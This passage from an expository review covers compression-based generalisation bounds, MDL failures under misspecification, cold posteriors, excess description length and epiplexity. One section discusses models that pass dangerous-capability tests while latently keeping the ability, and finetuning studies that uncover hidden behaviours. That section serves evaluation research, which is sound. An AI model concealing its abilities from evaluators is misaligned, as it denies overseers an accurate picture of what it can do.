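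A developer who adapts an existing model only needs to describe the changes, which can be very small, since the original model can be part of the agreed code. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter language model that learns by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. They trained a teacher with many adjustable values, then trained a student with very few to imitate it, and rounded each of the student's values to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it.

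The model samples its words at random, so its answers to the same problem can receive different rewards. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues drew the random numbers separately, which makes each answer a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

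Lamb and colleagues obtained guarantees for language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. They adapted five such judges using four data sets, the smallest with only 792 examples. In one set-up, the changes to an 8-billion-parameter judge were encoded as 32 numbers of 2 bits each. Each number also had its own 16-bit scale, so the total was 576 bits. Sharing one scale across all 32 numbers reduced this to 80 bits. With 792 examples, the simple Occam bound would be 50 percentage points above the training error for 576 bits and 19 points above it for 80 bits.

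The judges with the shortest descriptions were not the most accurate. On BeaverTails, a data set with about 300,000 examples, the judges with a single shared scale had guaranteed maximum error rates of 16.9% to 22.6%. Judges adapted with LoRA, the standard method, had no useful guarantee because their changes took at least 800,000 bits to describe, but their error on test data was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower.

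Both sets of guarantees require that the original model did not depend on the examples used to calculate the bound. This is hard to verify for public data sets, which may have been in the original model's training data. The guarantees no longer apply if the distribution changes, and for a judge, even a new system prompt for the model it monitors can change the distribution. Zhu and colleagues note that a model can be tested directly on labelled examples from the new distribution, with no penalty for description length, if it was chosen without them.

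### Tight bounds and explanations

Lotfi and colleagues argued that their bounds were tight enough to explain why neural networks generalise. Zhang and Louis (2025) dispute this in *Position*, arguing that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter a measure drastically while barely affecting the network's accuracy.

In one test, they trained a ResNet-50 network on Fashion-MNIST with different amounts of data and tracked the path norm, a measure of weight size that many researchers consider the best of its kind. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Dividing the second optimiser's learning rate by ten raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The test errors were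 similar in all three cases. In another test, the path norm kept changing long after the network had reached 100% training accuracy.

A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it had almost the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Louis made two criticisms of the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The first is that the compressed networks made many errors on their own training data, and these errors accounted for most of the bound. The ImageNet result supports this. The compressed network took 46.3 kilobytes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the description adds at most about 32 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. To reach a bound of about 94%, the network must have misclassified around 60% of its training images. The bound therefore mostly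 measures how much accuracy the compression destroyed, and it does not cover the original network, whose success needs explaining.

Second, the description length hardly changed as the training set grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A measure of what a network has learned should presumably increase when there is more to learn. But this test fixed the number of random directions, which largely determines the description length. Lotfi and colleagues chose that number separately for each data set, so the description length in their full method may vary more than this test suggests. Their experiment with shuffled labels also shows some sensitivity to the data.

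One objection Zhang and Louis considered is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which function a network learns. They agree, but only when changing the optimiser changes the network's predictions. They proved that for some networks, an exponentially growing learning rate produces exactly the same predictions at every step as a constant one, but much larger weights. Any measure that differs between the two is tracking something irrelevant to accuracy.

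They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training data. This is also a free energy, because as λ grows, Z approaches the prior probability of a model with no training errors, and −ln Z approaches the number of nats needed to single out such models. In their tests, this bound ranked the three data sets correctly and fell along with the error as the training set grew. But they calculated it with an approximation that treats networks as infinitely wide. The bound is stable partly because this approximation leaves out the effects of the optimiser and of the features that a real network learns during training.

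The bounds are still valid despite these criticisms, because a guarantee based on a badly compressed network holds for that network. Requential coding addresses some of the criticism, because its code length rises during training and differs between data sets. In one comparison, the code length was small for random strings, larger for images and largest for text. But it also depends on the choice of teacher, and Qiu and colleagues didn't test how much it varies with the optimiser.

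### Prequential regret and the generalisation gap

Another approach is to look for a description length that predicts which networks generalise best. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proposes the prequential regret, Blier and Ollivier's estimate of the information in the weights. The regret is the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the same labels. The paper sets out to prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights, under a code based on the networks that training could have produced from the same images with different labels.

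The theorem requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who has to infer them from the images, the training procedure and the final weights. The paper argues that this is typical when the network fits its data well and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. The condition fails if the network underfits, or if the weights nearly identify the labels.

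The second exception may be the usual case. If training is deterministic, changing a single label changes the updates, and two different sets of labels will rarely produce the same millions of 32-bit weights. The observer could then identify the labels almost with certainty, and the condition would hold only if the network's training loss were almost exactly zero. No one can check the condition directly for a realistic network.

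The paper then derives a PAC-Bayes bound. The code for the weights depends on the training images, so it is not fixed before the data. To get round this, the derivation starts with a pool of m + n examples, splits them at random into m training and n test examples, and includes the split in the description. If S is the number of possible splits, the bound is

kl(training error‖pooled error) ≤ (1/m) × [ln S + terms for the regret and the confidence level]

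where kl(a‖q) is the KL divergence between coins with biases a and q, and the pooled error is the error rate on all m + n examples.

The term for the split makes this bound vacuous. Suppose the network makes no training errors but gets every test example wrong. The pooled error is then n/(m + n), and the left side is

−ln(1 − n/(m + n)) = ln((m + n)/m)

The number of splits S is the product of the m fractions (m + n − i)/(m − i), for i from 0 to m − 1. Each fraction is at least (m + n)/m, so (ln S)/m is at least ln((m + n)/m). The bound therefore allows a test error of 100% even if the regret is zero. With 15,000 training and 10,000 test examples, the left side is 0.51 and the term for the split alone is 1.12. Training errors make the left side smaller, so the bound still allows a test error of 100%. The paper's other bound, for deterministic training, fails in the same way. Intuitively,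 a description long enough to specify the split is also long enough to specify a network that is wrong on exactly the test examples.

The experiments don't depend on these bounds. They covered 540 networks trained on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with three depths and various batch sizes, weight decays and random seeds. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and generalisation gap was 0.92, whether the gap was measured in loss or in errors. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100, regret also followed the gap closely, except for three networks that had barely fitted their training data and had negative regret.

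However, a high correlation is less surprising given that the regret per example and the generalisation gap in loss both subtract the final training loss from a loss on unseen labels. For the regret, this is the average loss on labels the network had not yet trained on, and for the generalisation gap, it is the test loss. Computing the regret requires no separate test set, but it does involve evaluating the network on held-out examples throughout training. The experiments compared the regret with estimates of information in the weights and hidden layers, but not with the simplest alternative, which is the loss on a portion of the training data set aside for testing.

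## When does the shortest description select the wrong model?

If one of the available models is the true one, MDL will usually find it given enough data. In practice the true distribution is rarely among the candidates, a situation called misspecification. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that MDL can then fail to settle on the best available model, however much data it is given.

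### Lucky classifiers

In their construction, every example has a label, 0 or 1, and an endless list of binary features. Each classifier uses the value of one feature as its predicted label. Suppose one good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. All the other classifiers are bad. They are all right on the easy 40% of examples, but on the hard 60% each is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others. Each bad classifier therefore has an error rate of 30%.

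The two-part code specifies a classifier and then lists the examples it gets wrong. About 600 of 1,000 examples are hard, and a given bad classifier gets them all right with probability 2^(−600). There are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of the first 2^600 or so will probably get all the hard examples right. If the codeword for classifier number k takes only slightly more than log2 k bits, specifying that classifier takes about 620 bits.

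| Classifier | Bits to name it | Bits for its errors | Total | Occam bound on its error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 717 | 718 | 24% | 20% |
| Bad but lucky | 620 | 0 | 620 | 46% | 30% |

MDL selects the lucky classifier. More data do not help, because the lucky classifier's name grows by about 0.6 bits per example, while the good classifier's list of errors grows by 0.72 bits. A different bad classifier is lucky each time, and the selected classifier's error rate stays at 30%. In general, MDL selects a bad classifier with error rate μ' over a good one with error rate μ whenever 2μ' is less than H(μ), the entropy of a coin with bias μ. The gap between the two error rates can be widest when μ is 20%, where MDL can select a classifier with an error rate of almost 36%.

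A Bayesian who averages over all the classifiers can do equally badly, but Grünwald and Langford also found an upper limit on the long-run error rate. Whenever the Bayesian average predicts the wrong label, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to the code length. The code length averages only slightly more than H(μ) bits per example, so the long-run error rate cannot exceed H(μ). If the best classifier's error rate μ is 1%, the limit is about 8%.

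The models are misspecified because they assume that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example. This assumption is false because the bad classifiers all agree on the label of every easy example, so anyone who looked at all the features would know that label. If the assumption were true, the posterior would concentrate on the good classifier.

The last two columns of the table show that minimising the Occam bound would have avoided the mistake. (The tighter form of the bound, for classifiers with no training errors, still puts the upper limit on the lucky classifier's error rate at 35%.) Grünwald and Langford proved that minimising the bound approaches the best available error rate under any prior that gives every classifier some probability. The bound limits the error rate directly, whereas the two-part code measures errors by the bits needed to list them.

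The construction is artificial, and it depends on the prior. If codeword lengths grow as 2 log2 k instead of log2 k, the proof requires 4μ' to be less than H(μ). It then no longer establishes a failure when the best error rate is 20%, but when the best rate is 1%, MDL can still double it.

### Easy points in regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus noise. The candidate models used the first p variables, with p from 0 to 50, and assumed the noise had the same variance at every point. This assumption was true in the first experiment. In the second, a coin toss decided whether each point was noisy, with twice the noise variance of the first experiment, or easy, with all the variables and the outcome exactly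 zero.

Although the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, the squared error of standard Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best model up to about 100 data points, and the posterior favoured models with far too many variables. Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove it. When the noise assumption was true, standard Bayes did very well in both cases.

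AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems with these data. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points also had a little noise. According to Grünwald and Roos, Rianne de Heide found the same problem on some real data sets in 2016.

### How a mixture of bad models compresses well

Bayesian predictions average over many models, and the average can differ from every individual model's prediction. Suppose the only available models are coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and the real coin is fair. Encoding the tosses with either model takes 1.32 bits per toss on average. It takes only 1 bit per toss with an equal mixture of the two, which gives heads a probability of one half.

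In the regression experiment, a model with 50 variables fits the early data closely, so its estimate of the noise is low. At an easy point every variable is zero, so the coefficients have no effect and the mixture's prediction is concentrated very near zero. At a noisy point the coefficients differ across the models, which spreads the prediction out. This change in spread matches the data better than a constant variance can.

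This can outweigh a bad regression line. The best single model has a variance of 1/40 everywhere. Suppose the mixture has a variance of 1/4000 at easy points and 1/40 at noisy ones, but the error in its line adds 0.1 to the squared error at noisy points. Compared with the best model, the mixture saves 3.3 bits at each easy point and loses 2.9 bits at each noisy one. It compresses the data better, although its average squared error is three times as large.

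Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the data came from a model drawn from the prior, the probability that the mixture's code would be at least K nats shorter than that model's would be at most e^(−K). In their experiment the mixture led the best model by more than 30 nats after about 90 points, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion. An implausibly short code is therefore evidence of misspecification. (The best model here means the one that predicts new data best on average. A mixture cannot give a shorter code than the model that fits the sample best in hindsight.)

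Standard Bayes still compresses the data well, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend it to anyone who only wants short codes. The failure matters to someone who uses the code length to find a good regression line. NML codes have almost the same lengths as Bayesian ones, so they have the same problem.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The proposed repair gives the data less weight. It raises the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data, to a power η below 1:

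posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(data | θ)^η

This posterior is the distribution Q that minimises

expected code length of the data + (1/η) × D(Q‖prior)

The factor 1/η acts as a temperature, like β in the beta-VAE. At η = 0.4 the temperature is 2.5, so each extra bit of divergence from the prior has to shorten the description of the data by at least 2.5 bits.

In the classifier example, setting η = 0.5 halves the weight of the good classifier's errors and reduces its total to about 360 bits. The lucky classifier's total is still 620 bits, because all of them are used to specify which classifier it is. But no single value of η is safe for every problem. Any η below about 0.55 excludes all the bad classifiers when the best error rate is 20%, but η has to be below about 0.25 when the best error rate is 1%.

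Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes. Choosing the η that gives the shortest prequential code fails because this criterion favours the mixtures that cause the trouble, and it tends to select a value close to 1.

1. List some candidate values of η, for example 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and compute the posterior from the points seen so far.
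3. Score the next point by the average loss of single models drawn from this posterior, not by the loss of their mixture.
4. Choose the value of η with the lowest total score.

In the coin example, the equal mixture has a loss of 1 bit per toss, but a coin drawn at random from it has an average loss of 1.32 bits. The score in step 3 uses the average loss, so it leaves out the benefit of mixing. In the misspecified regression, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 in most runs. It needed about twice as many points as in the correctly specified experiment to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information.

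The repair has several drawbacks. A smaller η makes learning slower, and SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes at choosing between models when the noise assumption was true. (In a regression with all 50 variables always included, it was better even then, because the prior was set for much larger coefficients than the true ones.) The method also needs a posterior for every candidate η at every data point, so 25 candidates and 100 points require 2,500 posteriors. Linear regression has formulas for these, but a neural network would need a great deal of training. The existing proof that SafeBayes works also assumes a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two models give the same outcome, and the regression experiments with SafeBayes don't meet this assumption.

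### Cold posteriors

Neural networks often benefit from the opposite change. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of an image classifier from its posterior and averaged the predictions. On CIFAR-10 these predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. They improved significantly when the researchers made the posterior sharper:

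p_T(θ | data) ∝ [p(data | θ) × prior(θ)]^(1/T), with T below 1

This is a cold posterior. Unlike SafeBayes, it applies the power to the prior as well as the likelihood. At T = 0.1, it counts every training example ten times. The posterior at T = 1 minimises free energy, so a colder one gives a longer description of the training labels, but it predicts new labels better.

Researchers disagree about what causes the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect* and the earlier literature discuss three candidates: the likelihood, the prior and the approximations used in the calculation.

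The likelihood may give the data too little weight. If a data set keeps only the images on which five people agreed, each label carries the evidence of five labellers, but the usual likelihood counts each label only once. With data augmentation, it is also unclear how many examples the altered copies of one image should count as. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation, and that cold posteriors can make predictions worse. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with careful data selection alone, with augmentation alone and with a poor prior alone. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that priors with heavier tails weaken the effect, and considers it not yet fully explained.

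The approximation method matters too. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods and four families of priors on three image data sets, without data augmentation. The prior family made little difference, but the method made a large one. Cooling helped most with methods that give each weight its own independent noise, as Hinton and van Camp's did. These methods were also the least accurate, even at their best temperature. Ensembles of several interacting networks depended much less on temperature. The study kept each prior's settings fixed. It also tried no temperature above 1, so it could not have detected a benefit from heating.

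*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) helps to reconcile these findings with the regression experiment. It shows that misspecification makes cooling useful only when the standard posterior underfits. In the regression experiment the posterior overfitted, and heating helped. The right temperature therefore depends on whether the standard posterior underfits or overfits, which a researcher has to find out by testing predictions.

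### A short code for any hypothesis

Even when a correct model is among the candidates, which model gives the shortest description depends on the description language. Any prefix code for hypotheses can be altered to favour one of them by giving that hypothesis the codeword 0 and putting a 1 in front of every other codeword. The result is still a prefix code. The favoured hypothesis now takes 1 bit, however long its codeword was before, and every other hypothesis takes 1 bit more than it did.

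In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), Pedro Domingos rejected the claim that the simpler of two models with the same training error will probably predict new data better. The theorems that seem to support this claim hold for any code chosen in advance, including one that gives the shortest codewords to the most complex models. In his view, overfitting comes from trying many models, not from the complexity of the one selected. He still accepted that people should prefer the simpler of two models that predict new data equally well, because simplicity is useful in itself.

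In *Occam's razor in machine learning*, Webb describes experiments in which software made decision trees more accurate by adding branches. This is evidence against using tree size to measure simplicity. It is weaker evidence against MDL, because MDL can use a code in which the larger tree has the shorter description.

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, rejects an argument that uses Solomonoff's theory of prediction to justify Occam's razor. Solomonoff's method favours data with short programs, and it converges to correct predictions whenever a computable process generates the data. This convergence is supposed to show that favouring simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg restates the method as a Bayesian mixture and concludes that its apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption that the process is computable.

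If a mixture gives the true distribution prior weight w, its expected code length exceeds the true distribution's by at most −log2 w bits in total, however the prior divides the remaining weight. Convergence therefore requires only that the true distribution has positive weight, and a prior that favoured long programs could satisfy this too.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the search for a universal predictor fails on its own terms, by generalising an argument of Hilary Putnam's. In the simplest version, a program runs any computable predictor and, at each step, prints the bit that the predictor gave the lower probability. Encoding the first million bits of output with that predictor takes at least a million bits, although the program that prints them is just the predictor and a short loop. So no computable code can compress every sequence that has a short program.

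### Does the choice of language wash out?

By the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant. Defenders of simplicity can cite this result, but the constant can be much larger than the description of a real data set. Sterkenburg's *Occam's data-compressor* defines the probability of a sequence relative to a particular computer, and the constant depends on which two computers are compared. A 10-kilobyte program for translating between their languages takes 80,000 bits, whereas Blier and Ollivier's code for all the MNIST labels took 4,100.

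Even if the constant is small compared with the whole description, it can change which model is selected, because selection depends on the difference in length between two descriptions. Suppose a language describes the wrong hypothesis in 1,000 fewer bits than the right one, but encoding the data with the wrong hypothesis takes 0.01 bits more per data point. The right hypothesis gives the shorter total description only after more than 100,000 data points. If the two hypotheses make identical predictions for all the data collected so far, those data cannot correct the mistake.

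One part of the MDL penalty, the ½ log2 n bits per parameter in a regular family, is less arbitrary. It is the same under any smooth prior that gives the relevant values some probability, because it reflects how hard it is to estimate parameters from limited data. But the modeller still has to choose which families to consider and how many bits to use to name each one.

### Guarantees for any code fixed in advance

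A second reply appeals to the Occam bound, which holds for any code that the user fixed before seeing the data, so the user cannot cheat by choosing a code to suit them. Someone who gives a hypothesis a one-bit codeword in advance, and then finds that it fits 50,000 examples, has excellent evidence for it, even if it looks complicated. An unsuitable code makes the guarantee weaker but still valid.

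However, a guarantee that holds for every code cannot show that one code is better than another, and the choice of code still matters on finite data. In Grünwald and Langford's example, minimising the Occam bound selects the good classifier if its name takes 1 bit. If its name takes 1,000 bits, minimising the bound selects a bad classifier with a short name until there are about 30,000 examples.

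The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends simplicity differently, arguing that preferring simple hypotheses is the most efficient route to the truth. Someone who starts with the simplest hypothesis, and adds a complication only when the data require it, avoids unnecessary changes of mind. This argument does not assume that the truth is simple, but it also does not ensure that the current hypothesis is right. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* describes some of the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in Kelly's theorems as less than compelling, but suggests that these problems can be solved.

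### The claim that real data are structured

The remaining reply is that the languages people use suit the world they live in. Compression can test part of this empirical claim. Neural networks greatly compress the true labels of MNIST but not random ones, so the true labels have patterns that these networks can express.

The match between a description language and its data is quite specific, however. Convolutional networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, and they lost their advantage in description length when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels. That assumption is true of photographs, and the designers knew this before they chose the architecture. The success of such a code is evidence for the assumption built into it, but it gives no reason to trust a short description in a language chosen without such knowledge.

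## Can description length measure how much reusable structure a model has learned?

Data can have a long description because they are rich in patterns or because they are noisy. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take 166 kilobits to describe, and a network learns nothing useful from them. If every image had the same label, the labels would take almost no bits, and a network would again learn almost nothing. The true labels took 45.3 kilobits with Blier and Ollivier's prequential code. That total includes both the patterns the network learned and the details it never learned to predict.

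In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to separate the two. One measured what a particular model gains from fine-tuning, and the other measured how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in a data set.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the prequential code length of n training labels and subtract n times the finished model's average loss on test data:

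EDL = [sum over i of ℓ(θ_(i−1); x_i, y_i)] − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i, θ_(i−1) is the model after training on the examples before it, and θ* is the finished model, which may have gone through the data many times. Moving the last term inside the sum gives

EDL = sum over i of [ℓ(θ_(i−1); x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*)]

Each label adds to EDL the extra bits needed to encode it because the model had not finished learning. On a graph of loss against training examples, EDL is the area between the first-pass loss curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

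Suppose fine-tuning steadily lowers the loss from 3 bits to 1 bit over the first 100 examples, and further examples bring no improvement. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle of 100 bits, however many examples follow. A second model that makes the same improvement in 10 examples has an EDL of 10 bits. The two models have the same loss before and after training, but the second needed far less information from the labels.

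Blier and Ollivier's estimate of the information in a network's weights subtracts the final loss on the training labels instead. If the network memorises those labels, their loss falls to zero, and the estimate counts all the memorised detail as information learned. EDL avoids this by using the test loss. William Whitney and colleagues had proposed a third version in 2020, surplus description length, which subtracts n times the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can reach. That minimum is usually unknown. Since no trained model in the class can have a lower expected loss, the expected EDL is at most the expected surplus description length, and the two are equal if training reaches the minimum.

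EDL can be negative, but its expected value cannot be if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Example i is new to the model θ_(i−1), so the expected loss on it is L(θ_(i−1)), that model's expected loss on any new example. The expected EDL is therefore the sum of the expected values of L(θ_(i−1)) − L(θ*), none of which is negative under this assumption. The assumption can fail when the learning rate is too high or when training continues long after the model has started to overfit.

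### Simple cases

With random labels from ten classes, a model that always predicts evenly needs 3.32 bits per label both during and after training, so its EDL is zero. Memorisation can make EDL negative, although Donoway and colleagues state that the expected EDL is zero for random labels in general. For example, if a model predicts evenly on its first pass through 50,000 labels, then memorises them and becomes so overconfident that its test loss is 6.0 bits per label, its EDL is about −134 kilobits.

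A single label can settle which rule applies. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it takes log2 8, or 3 bits, and the model can then predict every later label without error. Its EDL is 3 bits, although the label had only two possible values. The limit of 1 bit for a binary label applies to the average. In this example, "no" is seven times as likely, takes only 0.19 bits and rules out a single rule. (Donoway and colleagues' formal version also assumes that equally many rules predict each label, which is possible only if there are as many labels as rules.)

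Something similar may happen when a pretrained model needs very little fine-tuning. A model asked what 2 + 2 is might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". It can already add, so one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

Structure that applies only to rare inputs has little effect on the average loss. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the expected test loss by 0.05 bits. EDL per example can therefore be small even when the model has gained an ability that matters a lot on those inputs. The total EDL eventually reaches about the same value as for a rule that applies to every input, but this takes about 100 times as many examples.

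Some tasks require many separate facts. If there are K equally common facts, and each saves Δ bits once the model has seen it, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example (EDL divided by n) rises until n is about 1.79K and then falls. With 100 facts that save 1 bit each, it is 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. Donoway and colleagues treat this rise as a sign that a model is learning something new. When a model only has to find out which of its existing abilities to use, EDL per example falls from the start.

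Learning the answer format can hide the rise. Suppose a model takes 10 examples to learn to begin with "The answer is", which saves 4 bits, and 1,000 examples to learn to find the answer, which saves another 2 bits. If both losses fall steadily, a component that saves L bits after m examples contributes Ln²/(2m) bits to the EDL until n reaches m, and Lm/2 bits from then on. (The paper's formula for the early phase leaves out the factor of one half.)

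| Training examples | EDL per example, whole response | EDL per example, answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 0.3 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |

A researcher who scored whole responses and stopped at 100 examples would see only a fall, and might wrongly conclude that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

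### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

The distinction matters for safety because a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have it. If so, someone with little data and computing power could bring it out. An ability that the model lacks would take much more information to teach.

*Bits That Count*, the companion paper, reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

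The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that Donoway and colleagues describe. Teaching a model a related skill first, such as multiplication written with operators, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. EDL per example also changed from the pattern for a new ability to that for an existing one. In a control with shuffled labels, EDL fell to almost zero.

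The experiments also tested how much information a small set of trainable parameters can hold. Methods such as LoRA train a small add-on instead of the whole model. They began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for abilities the model already had, and above 1 bit per trainable parameter for new ones. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

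Other researchers count trainable parameters instead of bits. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

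*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for behaviours that a model already tends towards by finetuning a limited number of parameters. Training 5% of the parameters in a LoRA add-on made Google's Gemma 3 express emotional distress about as much as training all of them. Teaching it to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence took at least 25%. But Gemma 3 is multilingual, so it could presumably write Greek already. The number of parameters needed may therefore reflect how inclined a model is to do something, as well as whether it can.

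EDL has a similar ambiguity, because it depends on the training procedure. If a lower learning rate makes a model take twice as many examples to reach the same loss, its EDL doubles. Comparing models or tasks therefore requires using the same training procedure for each. A low EDL can also mean that the model learned nothing, so it indicates that the model already had the ability only if performance improved.

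### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines structure as a property of data relative to a limit on computation. Consider all programs that can calculate the probability of a data set X, and generate samples like it, within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + expected value of [−log2 P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits needed to encode X with P*. Together they make up a two-part code with a limit on running time. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a short repeating pattern has little of either.

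Pseudorandom numbers show why the limit is necessary. A secure generator can expand a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines every bit, but a learner that cannot search 2^256 seeds cannot exploit this. Assuming secure generators exist, the paper proves that their output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any learner limited to polynomial time.

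A deterministic program can also create structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule determines which cells of a grid live or die at each step. A learner with enough time can predict a distant state by applying the rule repeatedly. A learner with less time can improve its predictions by recognising recurring patterns, such as gliders that move across the grid, and learning what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program, so epiplexity can be higher for the learner with less time. The researchers have not proved this for the Game of Life, but they found a similar effect in rule 54, which updates each cell in a row using its own state and those of its two neighbours.

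Transformers were trained to predict the row 64 steps ahead. At first, more computation led to higher epiplexity. Beyond a certain amount of computation, models that wrote out intermediate states gave a shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These models had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers considered only trained neural networks. They estimated the length of each network's description from the area between its loss curve and its final loss. For one pass through fresh data, this is essentially the same calculation as EDL. To estimate epiplexity, they also varied the network's size and the amount of training data, and looked for the shortest total description within the computing limit. Training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations,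 and encoding a data set of M tokens takes about 2NM more.

The area is only a heuristic. It is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary, so it may not be an upper limit on the network's description length. A program of this length also might not be able to rebuild the network within the time limit. Requential coding, which describes a network by its differences from a teacher, solves both problems but takes 2 to 10 times as long to calculate. The loss-curve estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods mostly ranked data sets in a similar order.

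The effect of noise is easiest to see for a very large network whose loss after D tokens is E + (D0/D)^β, where E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The area under the curve and above the final loss is then

β/(1 − β) × D0^β × D^(1−β)

The estimate does not depend on E, so unpredictable detail does not count as structure. With β = 0.28, a typical value for language models, ten times as much data gives about 5.2 times the epiplexity. But a smaller β, which means slower learning, also increases the estimate when D is large. A high estimate may therefore mean that the data contain a lot of structure, or that the network is poorly suited to learning it.

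### Data order and transfer

In Shannon's theory, the total information in two items does not depend on their order, but order can matter for a learner with limited computing power. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be hard, so a text that gives the primes first is easier to predict than one that gives the product first.

The researchers tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. One version of each game listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game went. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on up to about 5 billion tokens. Putting the position first led to higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity when the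 models had enough computation, but the difference disappeared when they had little.

They then fine-tuned models with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, the two orders gave similar accuracy. On the other task, judging which side was ahead and by how much using nine categories, the model that had seen positions first was significantly more accurate. This fits the idea that it had learned more about positions, but it is a single comparison, and only one task showed a benefit. The researchers stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so a high value does not guarantee that the structure will suit a particular task.

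They also compared different kinds of data, using up to 6 × 10^18 operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. More than 99% of the information in the images was time-bounded entropy, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why pretraining on it transfers to so many other tasks, although text and images differ in many other ways.

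Another experiment used Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that favours training data on which the loss is falling fastest. For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, it gave higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling and better results on seven other tasks and two separate text collections. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, because favouring data with falling loss tends to increase the area under the loss curve. The better results on other tasks are more informative, but they come from comparing only two ways of selecting data.

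### Follow-up work

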